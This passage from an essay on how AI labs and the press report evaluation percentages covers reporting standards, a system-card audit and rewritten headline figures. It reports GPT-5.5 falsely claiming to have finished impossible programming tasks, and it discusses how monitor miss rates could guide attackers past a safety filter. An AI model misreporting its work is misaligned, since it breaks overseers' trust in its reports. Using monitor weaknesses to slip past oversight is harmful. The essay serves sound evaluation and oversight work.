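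In the sentence on what the number does not show, labs and evaluators should rule out the most likely misreading. "Results may not generalise" is true of every test, so it doesn't help readers interpret this one. For OpenAI's monitor, "This is not the rate at which the models refuse" would have been more useful.

### What existing guidance requires

Medicine has had a list like this since 2003, called the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD). The 2015 version has 30 items. Researchers who test a diagnostic method have to report how they selected patients, which results count as positive and whether they fixed that threshold in advance. They also have to give confidence intervals for their accuracy estimates and publish a table comparing the test's results with those of the best available check, such as a biopsy. Anyone can compute recall, precision and the false positive rate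 from this table, which has the same four-way layout as the one for the misuse filter at the start.

The table also shows how common the disease was in the study. STARD does not require studies to report precision at other base rates, so a doctor whose patients are less often ill has to calculate it. AI companies could adopt nearly all of STARD for filters and detectors, because people can label each case. STARD is much harder to apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, because no equivalent of a biopsy can establish which models are dangerous.

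The closest thing to STARD for those tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A lab has to state the number of questions, how it picked them if it used only some, the version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to get the best performance. It must also give a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and a comparison with human performance, or explain why that comparison would not make sense. All of this has to be in the report itself, so a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper does not count.

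None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires a false positive rate, a miss rate or a base rate. This is understandable for the test as a whole, because nobody can measure how often a danger test is wrong. STREAM instead requires the lab to say which scores, if any, would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, the lab must also say whether it set those scores before the test.

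The omission is harder to defend for the grader. A lab that uses an AI grader must say whether anyone compared it with human graders or another AI grader and, for full credit, how well they agreed. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlate at about 0.8 with the AI grader's. That correlation is useful, but nobody could use it to correct the model's score, because it doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict.

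The US standards institute NIST published AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmarks, in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. Princeton University's comment adds that evaluators should consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. Neither Smith's report nor Princeton's comment mentions false positive rates or base rates.

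The second document, AI 800-3, is about what an interval refers to. NIST's *New Report* explains the difference between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 80%, and more runs will not change that. The 95% interval for its accuracy on all questions of that kind runs from about 71% to 87%. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that one is better at that kind of question. A lab that publishes an interval should say which of these two accuracies the interval is for.

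A group of governments including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU followed in July with NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and considering whether recall or precision matters more for the purpose. A company that screens job applicants, for example, might want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or high precision to filter out weak ones.

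But the guide leaves out refusal tests, tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. STREAM leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies. So neither document covers the 98.7% from red-teaming, the 90.6% from a search for software flaws or the 29% from a test for deception, which are the kinds of results that make headlines. NIST's AI centre says it expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation.

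Most of this guidance is also written for specialists. The Box Commons, a small standards group, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft's advice on wording claims is aimed at researchers and developers, although insurers already use test results to price coverage. The group wants summaries for people who may not understand confidence intervals. This is reasonable, and the summaries would help journalists too.

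### How far system cards comply

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one test across the three reports met the criterion in full or in part.

The 16 criteria combine the best parts of three reports, so a headline like "AI labs meet 70% of reporting standard" would mislead. In the figures that Reed and colleagues give, no report came close to 70% for a single test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

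The gaps differed from company to company. On the virology test, Google published confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published the experts' scores without labelled intervals. In their reports, none of the three companies included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark or specified what results would have changed its conclusions.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, required models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI named the format it used but did not explain that an easier format might fail to separate two strong models, though SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came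 out.

Reed and colleagues ran into the same problem. To show why human scores matter, they added them to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests. But on the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version and the model had taken the easier one, a difference acknowledged in a note under the chart.

The audit probably makes the industry in 2025 look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports. Some other companies had published no report on their best model. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and they say others might reasonably judge some criteria differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. The audit can't show how many system cards publish both false positives and misses, because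 STREAM has no criterion for either.

### Three figures rewritten

In the trial with British press offices, four news stories in five left out a sentence about the limits of a study even when the press release included one. The headline sentence therefore has to be accurate without the note that follows it. Here is the 98.7%:

In a simulation, OpenAI's monitor blocked 305 of 309 conversations that testers had marked as unsafe. The simulation left out users who try again after a block. It also included no harmless conversations, so the share of those that the monitor would block is unknown.

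The sentence names the monitor and the conversations because retellings had replaced the monitor with the models and the conversations with prompts. It gives counts instead of a percentage because 98.7% looks more exact than it is, and one more miss would have made it 98.4%. An editor might well cut "in a simulation", but the rest would still describe the test fairly. The interval belongs in the system card, since "four got through" is probably a better warning for most readers. It is also unknown how closely the 309 conversations resembled each other.

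Anthropic's "true-positive rate" of 90.6% needs two results in the headline:

Anthropic's Mythos made 6,202 reports of serious software flaws. People checked 1,752 of them, of which 1,587 described a real flaw and 1,094 described a serious one. How the reviewers picked those 1,752 is unknown, and so is the share of existing flaws that Mythos missed.

The note no longer uses the term "true-positive rate", which means recall to a statistician. "Precision" would be correct, but few newspaper readers know its technical meaning. If the note gave only the first count, readers would assume that all 1,587 flaws were serious, because Mythos had rated them so. The note omits the confidence interval (about 89% to 92%) because such a narrow range would falsely reassure readers as long as nobody knows how the reviewers picked the reports.

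The 29% is the hardest to rewrite because OpenAI's system card does not give the number of runs:

> In 29% of test runs, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task. The number of runs is unknown, and the model did nothing deceptive on the testers' other tasks of this kind. It is also unknown how often users set impossible tasks, so the 29% figure is not the rate of lying in ordinary use.

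The impossible task is the object of the sentence, so an editor cannot easily remove it. "When testers set an impossible task, GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of runs" is just as accurate, but an editor short of space would delete the first half. "Falsely claimed" is a little weaker than "lied", but a reader can check whether a claim was false without knowing what the model intended. The headline leaves out the 7% for GPT-5.4 because many people would conclude that the newer model lies four times as often in general. With the number of runs, the headline could use counts instead of a percentage, as the other two do.

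### Objections

Security staff may worry that published error rates help attackers. If a monitor misses 1.3% of dangerous conversations, an attacker can work out that getting one through should take about 77 independent attempts on average. But attackers can also find this out by trying, and they can't learn from an overall rate which requests get through. STREAM allows a lab to give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. This works less well for error rates broken down by topic. Suppose a monitor caught 99% of requests about viruses and 70% of those about toxins. Attackers could use the two figures to choose a topic, but if the lab published only the average, everyone else would miss a serious weakness. Readers would also have to trust the institute's check without being able to repeat it.

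Base rates are often unknown, and a company may want to keep them confidential even if it knows them. That is why the minimum report uses hypothetical ones. A lab reveals nothing about its users by calculating what precision would be if 1 conversation in 1,000 were dangerous. If it also publishes the precision it has measured in use, however, anyone can work out the base rate from the two error rates:

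base rate / (1 − base rate) = (false positive rate / recall) × precision / (1 − precision)

For the invented filter, a measured precision of 32% would imply a base rate of (0.002 / 0.94) × (0.32 / 0.68), or about 1 in 1,000. A lab that wants to keep the base rate secret therefore cannot publish the precision, the true positive rate and the false positive rate together. If it uses hypothetical base rates instead, the plausible range may be too wide to give a useful answer. For the invented filter, precision ranges from 4% to 83%. A company could also call only the convenient base rates plausible.

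Some editors cut qualifiers, which is harder to do when the denominator is in the main clause. A lab can also supply a short version so that nobody else has to write one. A reporter, or a chatbot summarising the article, may still replace "305 of 309 conversations" with "99%". Researchers who studied press releases did not test whether counts survive better than percentages. The argument for counts is that a reporter who keeps the sentence will also keep its meaning.

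The most serious objection is that a lab can follow every rule and still choose a denominator that makes its results look good. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, and reports that covered only models with safeguards switched on. Publishing all the counts helps because critics can then use a different denominator, as Garrity did with Anthropic's ledger. It also helps if a lab commits to its main measure before the test, preferably by registering it with an outsider.

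Neither step deals with the choice of cases or definitions. STREAM assesses only how well a lab reports a test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. A definition can also be precise but have nothing to do with safety. In a deliberately absurd example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The only real remedy is for outsiders to choose some of the cases, as researchers did when they ran Pangram on old web pages. They can do that only if the company gives them access.

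### Four questions for any AI percentage

A journalist, campaigner or official who has only a percentage and the name of a company can still ask:

1. How many cases is this a percentage of, and what exactly was each case? "98.7% of 309 conversations that testers had marked as unsafe" is an answer, and "98.7% of risky prompts" is not.
2. Who chose the cases, and how common are such cases in ordinary use? If nobody knows, ask what the result would mean if they were ten times rarer.
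3. How often does the system make the opposite mistake? Anyone who quotes the share of attacks blocked should also know the share of harmless requests blocked.
4. Who or what decided that a case counted, how often is that judge wrong, and how many attempts did the system or the attacker get?
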